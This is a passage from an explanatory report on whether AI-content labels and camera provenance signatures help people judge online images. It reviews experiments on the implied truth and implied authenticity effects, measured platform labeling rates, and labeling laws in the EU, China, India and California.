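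The same arithmetic applies to their experiment, where 12 of the 18 headlines without a warning were true. A participant who knew this should have become 17 percentage points more confident in them. The actual rise was about one point on a 100-point scale, partly because nobody told participants how many headlines fact-checkers had examined. Many may also have overlooked the notice. About one in five of those asked said the headlines without a warning had been checked and verified.

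In a 2019 follow-up, the researchers made the warning hard to miss by stamping "FALSE" in red across the picture. They recruited 1,568 people who were willing to share political content and asked which of 32 headlines they would consider sharing. They also explained that fact-checkers had examined three quarters of the headlines and that those found true would carry no stamp. A third group also saw a "TRUE" stamp on most of the true headlines.

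| Headline | No stamps | FALSE stamps only | FALSE and TRUE stamps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False, with a stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, with a stamp | – | – | 46.0% |

When the researchers stamped only false headlines, participants' willingness to share unstamped false headlines rose from 29.8% to 36.2%. Also using a "TRUE" stamp removed this effect, because it made clear that nobody had checked the unstamped headlines. The share of participants who thought unstamped headlines had been verified fell from 38.3% to 16.0%.

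The remedy also made participants in the third group less willing to share unstamped headlines, including true ones. Half of the unstamped headlines were true, the same share as in the whole set, so participants had no reason to trust them less than if there had been no stamps. WITNESS fears a similar effect on genuine footage that has no signature.

A "TRUE" stamp is also hard to reproduce for AI content, because fact-checkers, not the person posting, applied it. The nearest equivalent would be a label backed by a camera's signature.

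### When warnings do more harm than good

Pennycook and colleagues worried that a small rise in belief across many unmarked headlines could outweigh a larger fall across a few marked ones. They estimated that warnings would increase average belief in false news if fewer than a third of false headlines carried one. Based on their accuracy ratings, the threshold is closer to a quarter, since the effects cancel out when rated accuracy falls by 0.032 for the 26% of false headlines with warnings and rises by 0.011 for the other 74%. Based on the sharing figures in the table, it is 32%. The threshold would be lower if people knew that fact-checkers examine few headlines, since a missing warning would then reassure them less.

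Delays in labeling add to the problem. According to a leaked email from 2017, Facebook took more than three days to attach its notice after fact-checkers had disputed a story. Until then, the story circulated without a warning.

Later research found that warnings had a larger effect on belief than in the experiments by Pennycook and colleagues, but not on sharing. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 people. Warnings reduced belief in the false posts that carried them by nearly 28% and sharing by about 25%, according to MIT IDE's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024). In the earlier experiments, Facebook's notice cut belief by about 15%, and the red stamp cut sharing by about 46%. But a high proportion of the false posts in the pooled experiments carried warnings, and platforms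 rarely label that many.

Labels can also make readers trust unlabeled content less. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite work by Hoes and colleagues in which three strategies against misinformation made people more suspicious of authentic information too. Someone who sees a warning may conclude that the other headlines have passed a check, or that false headlines are widespread.

### The same test with AI labels

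People who study manipulated media expected AI labels to similarly make readers trust unlabeled content more. First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* called this an "implied un-manipulated effect", and researchers now call it the implied authenticity effect.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested this question in April 2025 on 877 German Instagram users. Each participant saw 12 posts that imitated Instagram's layout. Six had photographs of real events, and six had AI-made or altered images that had circulated online, such as one of Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the boxing ring. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". For every post, the researchers asked participants whether the event pictured had taken place.

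Both labels lowered belief in the labeled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also raised belief in the unlabeled images by 0.019 (95% CI 0.006 to 0.031), about a fifth as much.

This rise is harmful only for fake images, since more belief in real photographs is an improvement. Belief rose by 0.024 for real photographs and by 0.011 for unlabeled AI images, an increase too small for the researchers to distinguish from zero. Across the 12 posts, the labels lowered total belief in the three labeled fakes by 0.27 points, and raised it by 0.14 for the six photographs and by about 0.03 for the three unlabeled fakes. Only the last change was in the wrong direction, so on balance participants judged the posts more accurately.

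The result would be less favorable under voluntary labeling. The researchers labeled fakes at random, so every fake had an equal chance of losing credibility. When posters decide, the drop of 0.09 falls on people like the illustrator, who weren't deceiving anyone, while deceptive images can only gain. The threshold for fact-checkers' warnings therefore doesn't carry over, because honest users could label all of their AI images and no deceiver would lose credibility. Voluntary labels can still give real photographs some extra trust, and in this experiment photographs gained more than fakes did.

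Two larger or more detailed tests had somewhat different results. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. When only some of the AI images had labels, people thought the unlabeled images were more authentic, as in Germany. The labels also made people less likely to believe or share labeled posts, even when the claims were true.

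In *It Works When It Works*, however, Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025) found that labeling had almost no overall effect on how people judged unlabeled AI images. Their explanation is that two reactions canceled out. People who had seen labeled images inferred that an image without a label was more likely to be human-made, but also became more suspicious of images in general.

If both reactions are common, the net effect could vary by audience. A label may teach someone who has never thought about AI images that they exist, and make them warier of everything, but someone who already suspects every picture has less to learn from it and may be reassured when a label is missing.

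### From "not AI" to "true"

A viewer who sees the flood picture without a label might conclude that AI probably didn't make it, which is reasonable if enough people label their AI images, as in the earlier feed of 1,000 posts. The viewer might also conclude that the caption is true, but that doesn't follow, because the picture could be a real photograph of a different flood.

The German experiment can't separate these conclusions because all of its photographs showed events that had happened. Anyone who correctly guessed that a picture was a photograph was also right that the event had happened.

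Höltervennhoff and colleagues varied whether a post's image was AI-made independently of whether its claim was true. They showed 24 social media posts, six for each combination, to 1,354 people from the US and EU and asked whether they believed each claim. One group saw no labels, a second saw labels on every AI image, and a third saw labels that were wrong a third of the time. Half the labeled claims and half the unlabeled claims were true, so a label gave no information about whether to believe the post.

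The researchers' statistical model gives the following approximate figures for a typical participant and post, with the two groups that saw labels combined.

| Post | Judged correctly without labels | Change when labels were present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI image, false claim | 84% | 3 points better |
| AI image, true claim | 45% | 5 points worse |
| Human-made image, false claim | 72% | 3 points worse |
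| Human-made image, true claim | 35% | None detected |

Participants seem to have treated the AI label as a judgment of whether the claim was true. They rejected more claims, both true and false, when the accompanying image was labeled. They also accepted more false claims that came with a human-made picture, such as a post about a previously unknown species in Chernobyl. Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

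This is stronger evidence of harm than the German result, because readers were wrong to believe these posts and the effect was too large to attribute to chance. It also suggests that a labeling rule might help people who deceive without using AI, such as by putting a false caption on an old photograph.

For false claims, labels lowered belief in labeled posts by nearly as much as they raised belief in unlabeled ones. If the same held elsewhere, labels would reduce belief in false posts overall only where more than about half of those posts had labeled AI images. A platform where most misleading posts use real pictures, or where deceivers don't label their AI images, would not reach that share.

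The experiment may exaggerate the mistake, though. Participants knew their task was to identify false claims, which may have made them more likely to treat a label as a clue. The posts that paired an AI image with a true claim were also partly artificial, because the researchers couldn't find enough real examples and rewrote the captions of false ones. Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong found that labels changed what people thought about an image's origin but not whether they thought its content was true.

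### Small effects, many posts

A rise of 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1 is small, but it could affect many people when content spreads widely. The fake video of damage in Haifa had more than 700,000 views, so if a rise of 0.011 meant that 1.1% more viewers believed it, that would be about 7,700 people. Pawelczyk and colleagues argue similarly that even a small increase like the one they found could matter at the scale of a platform, and that it shouldn't be judged only by its size relative to the direct effect of labels.

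The same multiplication applies to honest posts, which made up 600 of the 1,000 posts in the feed, compared with 40 deceptive ones. With the German estimates, labels would add 14.4 points of belief across the real posts and 0.44 across the deceptive ones, so they would do net harm only if believing one more fake were more than about 33 times as bad as doubting one more real photograph. If deceptive posts gained as much per post as real ones, the threshold would be 15 times. A fake picture above a donation link could easily be that harmful, but most fake pictures of beaches are unlikely to be.

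These estimates come from surveys, and the effects may well be smaller in a real feed. A quarter of the German posts carried labels, and a real feed may have fewer. Under the formula for headlines, if people start out thinking a headline has a 50% chance of being real, the lack of a label raises that to just under 53% when they think platforms label only 10% of fakes, and to 67% when they think platforms label half.

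People also have to notice labels before they can draw conclusions from a missing one. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* (2025) tested the tags that Twitter put on state-affiliated media in 2022. The tags did not change how accurate Americans found false claims from those outlets, probably because people overlooked them, although fact-checkers' labels did. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* found that labels did draw attention when 30 people in a laboratory looked at one face at a time, and that labeled faces got more and shorter glances. Someone scrolling past hundreds of posts will probably notice less, and a label that Meta has moved to the options menu is even easier to miss.

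Experience might also weaken the inference. In focus groups that Höltervennhoff and colleagues held before their survey, a few people said they would quickly lose trust in labels if an obvious AI image lacked one. People see such images in their feeds every day. In the survey, though, participants kept relying on labels even when a third of the labels were wrong. The survey took only ten minutes and gave participants no feedback on their answers, so they had little chance to learn.

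Other differences could make the effect larger outside a survey. The German participants had an average age of 31 and scored 4.3 out of 5 for internet skills, and only four of the 877 were 65 or older. Older participants and those with weaker internet skills were more inclined to believe the images. If these groups also trust a platform's labels more, surveys of young, skilled users underestimate the effect.

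### What would settle it

The German experiment is too small to show whether unlabeled fake images gain credibility. Its participants gave about 3,500 ratings of these images, including ratings from the group that saw no labels. Given how much the ratings varied, reliably detecting a rise of 0.011 would take roughly 14,000 ratings in each group if each came from a different person. The experiments with 11,044 people come closer to that size.

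A platform could test whether labels make people trust unlabeled posts more. It could randomly assign some users to see no AI labels for several months and vary the share of AI posts that carry labels for everyone else, from one in ten to nearly all. Hidden marks would let it find many AI posts whose creators had not disclosed anything. It could occasionally ask users whether AI made a post they had just seen and, separately, whether the post's claim was true, and it could collect enough answers in a day. The most important posts to ask about are fakes without a hidden mark and old photographs with false captions, so fact-checkers would have to identify a sample of both.

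Repeating the questions each month would show whether people learn how little a missing label means. An extra group could see a "verified" label on photographs with a valid camera signature. This would test whether the benefit of the "TRUE" stamp carries over to that label, and how much the label lowers trust in genuine photographs that lack it.

Pennycook and colleagues complained that Facebook had made it extremely difficult for academics to run studies on its platform. Independent researchers can still build an imitation feed and pay people to scroll through it for several weeks. They can match the share of labeled posts and the kinds of deception to those on a real platform, then test whether belief in unlabeled fakes and falsely captioned photographs rises as honest users label more. If it does and the increase lasts through those weeks, Cooke's objection holds for the posts he worries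 about. If belief rises only for real photographs, voluntary labels help honest people without helping deceivers.

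## How much AI content is labeled in practice, and do laws change it?

A viewer can learn much from a missing label only if most AI posts are labeled. In the earlier example of a 1,000-post feed, honest users were assumed to label 75% of their AI posts. Journalists and researchers who measured the real labeling rate, the share of AI-made items that carry an AI label, have mostly found lower figures.

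### Test posts

Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, tested how platforms label AI content in 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labeled 169 of them (33%). Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. TikTok labeled only the videos made with its in-app tool.

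In a second round of tests in March 2026, Indicator used more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. Whether a label appeared depended on the tool, the platform and the device used for the upload.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, ran a similar test on September 21, 2026 with a wider range of tools. They asked ten popular generators for a realistic picture or video of a person walking down the street, posted the 17 resulting files on four platforms, and checked for labels after 24 hours. The platforms labeled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

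| Platform | March 2026, Indicator | September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues | September, files from Google, Meta and OpenAI only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) | 5 of 5 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) | 3 of 5 |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) | 4 of 5 |
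| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) | 1 of 2 |

The last column is a fairer comparison with March, when Indicator used only those three companies' tools. Instagram clearly improved, but the numbers for TikTok and YouTube are too small to tell whether they did. All the September uploads also came from one account on one day.

Most of the uploads that platforms failed to label carried a hidden mark. Fifteen of the 17 files had one, but the platforms labeled only 34 of the 52 uploads of those 15 files (65%). TikTok labeled neither of the OpenAI files, although both carried Content Credentials, which it is supposed to read. The platforms also stripped most of the marks during upload, so a picture downloaded from one platform and posted elsewhere carries less evidence that it is AI-generated. The marks that survived were those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools can read.

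These testers left the marks in place and relied on the platforms to add labels, so their results show how well platforms read marks on content that nobody tried to disguise. The travel page's owner is in roughly the same position. In Wu and colleagues' worked example, hiding AI use stopped being worthwhile once the detector was right about 74% of the time, even without a penalty. By that standard, the owner would gain from hiding his AI use on X but not on Instagram.

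### Posts by other people

In late August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts from the same four platforms by searching for 20 keywords. Fifteen keywords concerned risky subjects, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and five concerned AI, such as "madewithai". They then checked 500 posts by hand for what EU law calls deepfakes, which are AI-made or altered images, audio or video that resemble something real or plausible and would falsely appear authentic.

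The researchers found 43 deepfakes among the 400 posts on risky subjects, and 14 of them (33%) carried a platform's AI label. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

Labels were more common on posts that the researchers found through the AI keywords, probably because people who write "madewithai" in a caption are also willing to label the post as AI-generated. Across both groups, 58% of AI content carried a platform label or another visible notice, such as a generator's logo in the corner.

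About 9% of all posts on the risky subjects carried an AI label. If that share held for the 400 posts, a post without a label had an 8% chance of being a deepfake, compared with 11% for the whole group. This is a much smaller drop than in the earlier example, where a missing label cut the chance that a post was synthetic from 40% to 18%.

The real labeling rate may be even lower. The researchers counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most skillful fakes. They could not confirm that five posts that the platforms had labeled were AI-made.

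Platforms seem to add a larger share of the labels than they did in 2025. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite an August 2025 study of TikTok accounts that used AI agents to produce content. Creators had labeled 30% of the posts and TikTok had labeled 1%. In the 2026 sample, creators had added about 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok, which suggests that platforms added most of the rest.

### People who mean to deceive

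These figures don't measure how often deceivers label their content. The legal definition of a deepfake doesn't depend on the poster's intentions, so the 43 may include jokes and harmless spam as well as the fabricated war footage that the researchers describe. Some deepfakes were in longer compilation videos, where viewers could easily miss them.

The closest evidence comes from X, where users can attach corrections called community notes to misleading posts. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, a study of five years of posts with these notes found that 11% of the notes referred to AI-generated content, but only 1% of the posts mentioned AI in their captions. Even if all those captions were on posts with an AI note, only about one in eleven posts with such a note would have disclosed the use of AI. The study somewhat exaggerates concealment, because a post that openly mentions AI is less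 likely to need a correction.

Music provides direct evidence of people removing marks. *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026) describes a major record company's report that reached the Guardian in December. According to the report, AI-generated songs with millions of plays had no label on Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube, Deezer or Tidal, and the same release could be labeled on one service but not another. The report rated Deezer the most consistent. Deezer replied that songs can slip past its detector if uploaders use tools made to remove traces of AI.

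The report lists examples without giving a labeling rate, and record companies compete with AI music for listeners, but the services' replies support much of it. YouTube added labels to the songs the Guardian pointed out. It had begun labeling AI songs in October using its own detection, according to *YouTube labels AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026). Apple asked the record labels and distributors to review and tag the tracks, which returns the decision to those who had left the tags off. Spotify labels AI performers only if listeners might mistake them for humans. Some of the performers in question presented themselves as human but still had no label when the Guardian published its story.

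By one count, advertisers disclose even less. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a study by Resemble AI, which sells detection software. The company ran 37,768 images and videos from Facebook and Instagram ads through its own detector, which flagged 3,379 as AI-made or altered. Only two of the flagged ads mentioned AI in their text. The company also checked 971 files for metadata about their origin and found none.

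Resemble profits if people believe that undisclosed AI is everywhere, and its detector can err. But even if nine in ten flags were wrong, only 2 of about 340 AI files (0.6%) would have come with a disclosure. A more serious limit is that the company searched only the ads' text, which doesn't include notices that Meta adds itself. It also couldn't tell where most of the ads ran, so the number that broke a law is unknown. Advertisers such as Lufthansa, which was in the sample, are not fraudsters, so the count is better evidence of ordinary commercial reluctance to disclose than of deception.

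### Labels that are wrong

Platforms can also label content that AI did not make, as Meta did when it put its "Made with AI" notice on retouched photographs. Detectors will make more of these mistakes as platforms rely less on marks. *Unspectacular Feed* tested a publicly available detector on 200 real images and 200 that AI had made or edited. The detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of the real images. It caught 73% of the fully generated images but only 35% of the edited ones.

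The detector wrongly labels 4.5% of real posts, but the share of its labels that are false depends on how much of the content is synthetic. In the feed with 600 real posts and 400 synthetic ones, it would label 216 synthetic posts correctly and 27 real ones wrongly, so 11% of its labels would be false. If only 50 of the 1,000 posts were synthetic, it would label 27 of them and 43 real posts, so most of its labels would be false. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, YouTube partly addresses this problem by letting creators remove labels applied by its internal detector, but not labels based on more reliable signals. Creators whose real posts were wrongly labeled can then correct the error, but dishonest creators can also remove correct labels.

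Self-declared labels go wrong even when nobody is lying. In the *Unspectacular Feed* study, 15 creators acted as the editor of an online magazine and disclosed AI use in the same three war images. A reporter had told them by email what AI had done.

| Image | How the 15 creators described the AI's role |
| --- | --- |
| Airstrike, entirely AI-generated | Simulated a scene (9), extended a scene (2), enhanced the picture (2), simulated a public figure (1), cleaned up audio (1) |
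| Radar site, origin uncertain | Simulated a scene (8), reconstructed a scene (4), corrected color (1), stabilized the picture (1), cleaned up audio (1) |
| Gravesite, a real photograph that AI had altered | Corrected color (6), enhanced the picture (3), cleaned up audio (2), one each for four other techniques |

Five of the 15 descriptions of the airstrike presented AI's role as extension, enhancement or audio cleanup, which would lead a reader to think that AI had only worked on an existing recording. The researchers supplied no original for the radar image, yet nine creators attached a "source" picture.

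All of them declared that AI was involved, so a plain AI label would have been right every time. The errors were in the details they gave. This complicates the Kickstarter finding that specific disclosures hurt creators less than vague ones, because viewers may reward details that are false. The study was small, and the creators were describing other people's images. They would presumably describe their own more accurately.

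Experts also have trouble classifying borderline cases. When pairs of researchers in the *Drowning in AI Slop* study separately classified the same posts, they agreed on 79% to 98% of them, depending on the question, and settled the rest by discussion. A rule that punishes people for missing labels needs to be clear enough for ordinary users to tell which posts require one.

### What the EU requires

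Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires providers to mark their systems' output and deployers to visibly disclose deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

Systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2 to add marks, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* (2026) reports that this was the only Article 50 duty lawmakers delayed. Content published by August 2 needs no label.

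The travel page's owner is probably bound by the rule, even though he doesn't intend to defraud anyone. He earns money from his page, so his use of AI isn't purely private, and his beach counts as a deepfake because such a place could plausibly exist. The fraudster is bound too, but he is already breaking laws against fraud. The illustrator has a lighter duty because her picture belongs to a story. Mondaq's *Part 2 AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) transparency obligations* explains that for evidently fictional, artistic or satirical works, a deployer may disclose in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

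Several others fall outside the rule:

- **Private individuals.** The Act exempts purely personal, non-professional activity. Rijsbosch and colleagues think this could cover a large share of social media users. The European Commission's draft guidelines took a narrower view in May. According to the blog ravinote (2026), the draft stated that publishing a deepfake "should not be considered a purely personal non-professional activity".
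- **Platforms.** A company that only passes on other people's content is not a deployer, although the guidelines encourage it to keep existing marks and labels, according to William Fry's *Part 1 AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) transparency obligations*.
- **Publishers with real editors.** AI-written text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A quick check is not enough, Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, chatbots, AI-generated text* (2026) warns.

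The exemption for platforms matters most, because platforms show the labels. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks their services create for elections, public security and fundamental rights. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do this but does not require them.

Companies that breach Article 50 of the EU AI Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National market surveillance authorities enforce the article and are not bound by the Commission's final guidelines, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*.

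### The voluntary code

The Commission published a code of practice in June 2026 that shows companies how to comply. About 190 organizations had signed by the end of July, and 266 by November 18, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 signed the part on marking and 219 signed the part on visible labels. Signing is optional, but companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply, and they may get more questions from regulators, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

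The number of signatures is a poor measure of how much content carries marks. The signatories include Resemble AI and many small agencies, local newspapers and consultancies. At least among popular tools, companies mark their output whether or not they have signed. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested ten tools, and only those from Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to signatories. The makers of Grok, CapCut, Adobe's generator, HappyHorse, Kling, Luma and Runway have not signed, yet six of these seven tools put machine-readable marks in their files. Luma's tool relied on a visible logo alone.

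### China, India and California

Other governments have chosen different people to bind.

| Law | Who must act | Who is left out | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China, since September 2025 | Providers add labels and hidden marks, platforms check files for marks, and posters declare AI use | Providers, for copies that users ask to have without a visible label | No fine of its own; authorities apply existing laws |
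| India, since February 2026 | Platforms label AI content; the largest also make users declare it and check what they declare | Text and routine editing | The platform can lose its legal protection against claims over users' posts |
| California, since August 2026 | Providers with over a million monthly users add hidden marks and offer a visible label | People who post, smaller providers, and text | $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately |

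China's rules come closest to what supporters of enforcement want, because they cover every step from generating content to displaying it. A fraudster who strips the mark from an AI-generated flood picture breaks the rules, and the platform must still look for traces of AI. But the rules let a user ask a provider for a copy without a visible label if he accepts responsibility for labeling it himself, and the provider must keep a record of the request.

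India puts most of the responsibility on platforms, which can no longer simply accept what a user declares. California's law does not initially apply to platforms or the people who post content. From January 2027, it will require large platforms to show users any origin data a file contains.

China's internet regulator has announced action against accounts that posted AI content without labels, but the number of accounts punished does not measure the share of AI posts that carry labels. A rise in that number could reflect more violations or more policing. It is unclear whether regulators in the EU, India or California have penalized anyone for a missing label. No authority in the EU could have fined the provider of an older system for unmarked output before December 2, and most generators in use are older systems.

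### Did labeling rise because of the laws?

Labeling by platforms rose between October 2025 and September 2026, and the laws explain at most part of the rise. Four of the five platforms in Indicator's tests had improved by March, five months before Article 50 applied. YouTube introduced its new detection system in May, and Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest this may be why labels were much more common on YouTube videos uploaded from July onward. They also found that the share of posts with labels grew in each successive period, but an increase in AI content would produce the same pattern.

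Companies prepare for laws before they take effect, so a law could still have caused an early rise. The Digital Services Act is a less encouraging precedent. Its duties on risk have applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, but two years later platforms still failed to label two thirds of Indicator's test posts.

The EU's timetable allows a better test. Tools released after August 2 had to add marks at once, while older tools had until December 2. If marking jumped in December among older tools but not newer ones, the deadline would be the likely cause. This jump wouldn't be visible among popular tools, since nearly all of them already add marks. But the 2025 test of 50 image generators, only 19 of which added marks, included many obscure ones, so somebody could look for the jump by repeating it with the same generators.

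Platforms must report their moderation decisions to a public EU database, but it has no filter for labeling, so it can't currently show how often they label AI content. Instagram tagged about 9% of its reported decisions between January 2025 and September 2026 as concerning synthetic media, and 99.97% of those were removals or reductions in visibility. The European Commission could ask platforms to report each label and whether the poster, a hidden mark or a classifier prompted it.

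Researchers would need to measure labeling of deceptive content separately. They could take posts that fact-checkers have identified as AI fakes, record whether each had a label when it began to spread and who had added it, and repeat this every few months. To detect a rise in the labeled share from 33% to 50%, they would need about 130 fakes in each round. At the rate in the *Drowning in AI Slop* sample, finding that many deepfakes by keyword search would mean checking about 1,200 posts by hand, and researchers would still have to judge which deepfakes were meant to deceive.

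## Does signing authentic content work in practice?

A signature helps the flood photographer only if her camera can make one, the platform keeps it, and her viewers notice it and understand what it proves.

### Who signs

Lynch and Hanna report that the camera app on Google's Pixel 10 phones, which signs photos by default, has the highest security rating C2PA currently defines. Google planned to extend signing to video on Pixel 8, 9 and 10 phones, according to TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create*. By contrast, Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones in 2025 attached Content Credentials to a photo only if someone had edited it with AI, so the credentials served as a hidden mark of AI use and ordinary photos got no proof of authenticity, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025).

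Camera makers have mostly offered signing to enthusiasts and professionals. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to sign pictures, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Nikon, Sony and Fujifilm have also added signing to some models. Canon (2026) began offering a signing system in May, but it is for news organizations, works with two camera models, and launched only in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

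Some publishers sign too. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, links to signed content from the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and the German broadcaster WDR on its page *Sample Content from Verified News Publishers*. The WDR item is a test video, and one of the CBC pictures no longer passes the check because CBC signed it with an older certificate. Media Cluster Norway's *Increasing Trust With Media Provenance In Newsrooms* (2025) describes a project that aims to bring the standard to 80% of Norway's media industry.

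Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what share of online pictures carry a camera's signature. The share is probably small, since few devices sign by default and people keep their phones for years. If one authentic picture in 50 were signed, an unsigned picture in the earlier feed of 600 photographs and 400 synthetic pictures would have a 40.5% chance of being synthetic, compared with 40% if nobody signed. Viewers would therefore learn almost nothing from a missing signature.

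A California law, AB 853, could raise the share. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.3* requires companies that make cameras, phones and other capture devices to build in a hidden mark that gives the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version number, and the time and date. Devices must add the mark by default but let users choose whether to include it. The mark need not include the owner's name or the location, which should reassure people who film the police. The requirement applies only "to the extent technically feasible" and only to devices first produced for sale in the state on or after January 1, 2028, so a phone made in 2027 could still be taking unsigned pictures in 2034.

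The same California law addresses one of the gaps in marking synthetic content. From January 2027, it will bar sites that host AI systems from knowingly offering any that don't add the required marks.

### From the camera to the viewer

Suppose the photographer takes her flood picture with a Pixel 10 and posts it. The upload will probably strip the picture's Content Credentials, as most uploads do, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight major platforms, and all eight removed them, according to the text of its report in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was synthetic, in a notice inside the description. Uploading still removed most marks on AI files in the September 2026 test by Rijsbosch and colleagues.

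Both tests used AI-generated files, and there seems to be no comparable test of signed photographs. A camera's record is stored in the same kind of data, so platforms probably strip it too. A platform can read the data before discarding it, as TikTok does to label AI content, and could then show its own notice that a camera took the picture. Viewers would have to trust that notice, because the file would no longer contain the proof.

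Platforms have been slower to show notices of this kind than AI labels. Google said in May 2026 that Meta would start labeling camera-captured media on Instagram, but Meta gave no details when asked, according to The Verge Today (2026). C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok had joined the standard's steering committee in July, which gives TikTok a say in the technical rules but doesn't commit it to showing viewers a badge.

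The research review *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) describes one technical remedy, a watermark in the picture that points to a copy of the signed record stored elsewhere. Software can then find the record after a screenshot or upload has removed it from the file.

Many readers miss the record even on a publisher's own site, where nothing strips it. Media Cluster Norway and the broadcaster TV 2 showed 2,032 people a prototype icon, an "i" in a shape like the official Content Credentials badge. Of those people, 60% did not notice the icon and 28% identified it. When asked what it meant, 79% said it meant they could get more information about the content, and only 5% said it meant someone had verified the content's authenticity.

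These losses compound. If one in ten of the 600 photographs in the feed is signed, platforms pass on half of the signatures, and 28% of viewers notice the badge, the average viewer would notice a badge on about 8 photographs.

### How people read a signature

The best evidence that signatures help honest publishers comes from *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, by Trattner, Forstner and colleagues. In late 2024 they showed 6,114 people in the US, the UK and Norway previews of news articles with real pictures. Some pictures had no record of origin, some had only a badge, and others had a panel with a shorter or longer account of where the picture came from. Participants rated the news source and its pictures on seven-point scales.

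| What readers saw | Rise in trust in the source | Rise in credibility of the pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Badge only | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Source, date, place and a note on edits | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Full details, including how the picture was verified | 0.50 | 0.77 |

These gains are substantial compared with the penalty for disclosing AI use, which lowered the credibility of health messages by 0.18 points on a scale of the same length. The gains were slightly larger for less trusted outlets, such as the British tabloid The Sun, than for outlets like the BBC. The badge alone did not increase trust in American sources.

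Every picture was real, so the experiment can't show whether signatures help people tell real pictures from fake ones. The researchers made up some details about pictures when the real ones weren't public, and they used the same placeholder text for edits throughout. Readers could not check any of this information, but it still raised their trust. The panel's appearance and detail persuaded them, and a dishonest website could copy both without any cryptography.

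Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) ran an earlier experiment that did include deceptive posts, reported in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*. They built an imitation of Twitter and asked 595 people in the US and the UK to rate nine posts, seven with images and two with videos. Participants then saw the same posts again with an icon that opened a record of each file's origin and edits. For about half of the participants, every record was complete. For the others, some records were incomplete, as when someone edits a file in a program that doesn't support the standard, and some were invalid, as when someone tampers with the record.

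| State of the record | Change in trust, honest posts | Change in trust, deceptive posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete, like every other record in the feed | None detected | −0.24 |
| Complete, in a feed where some records were broken | +0.19 | −0.15 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.66 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −0.68 |

Complete records worked best against deceptive pictures combined from several sources. When participants could see the original pictures in the record, their belief in the claims fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points on the five-point scale. A record of edits could not help with another post, which paired a genuine photograph of a meteor passing near a volcano with a caption suggesting the meteor had fallen into it.

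Invalid records reduce trust in honest posts. One honest news article lost about 1.1 points more trust when its record was invalid than when its record was complete. Feng and colleagues think participants confused the credibility of the record with that of the picture. One participant asked for "green for trustworthy, red for untrustworthy", although a misleading picture can have a valid record and a true picture can have an invalid one.

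Deceivers could exploit this by deliberately damaging the records of genuine posts to make people doubt them, as Feng and colleagues point out. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) uses the term "sociotechnical attacks" for attacks that exploit how people and technology interact, including misplaced trust in records of origin. Overselling makes such attacks easier, and *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* finds that promotional materials and public statements by supporters of the standard have sometimes claimed more than it delivers.

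The experiment included only two posts with incomplete records and two with invalid ones, so the results may partly reflect those particular posts. Participants also rated everything twice, and many must have guessed that the researchers expected the records to change their minds.

Taken at face value, the figures mean that an honest photographer gains 0.19 points of trust if her record arrives complete and loses 1.14 if it arrives invalid. She would be better off not signing if more than about one signature in seven arrived invalid. A platform harms her less by stripping her record completely than by damaging it.

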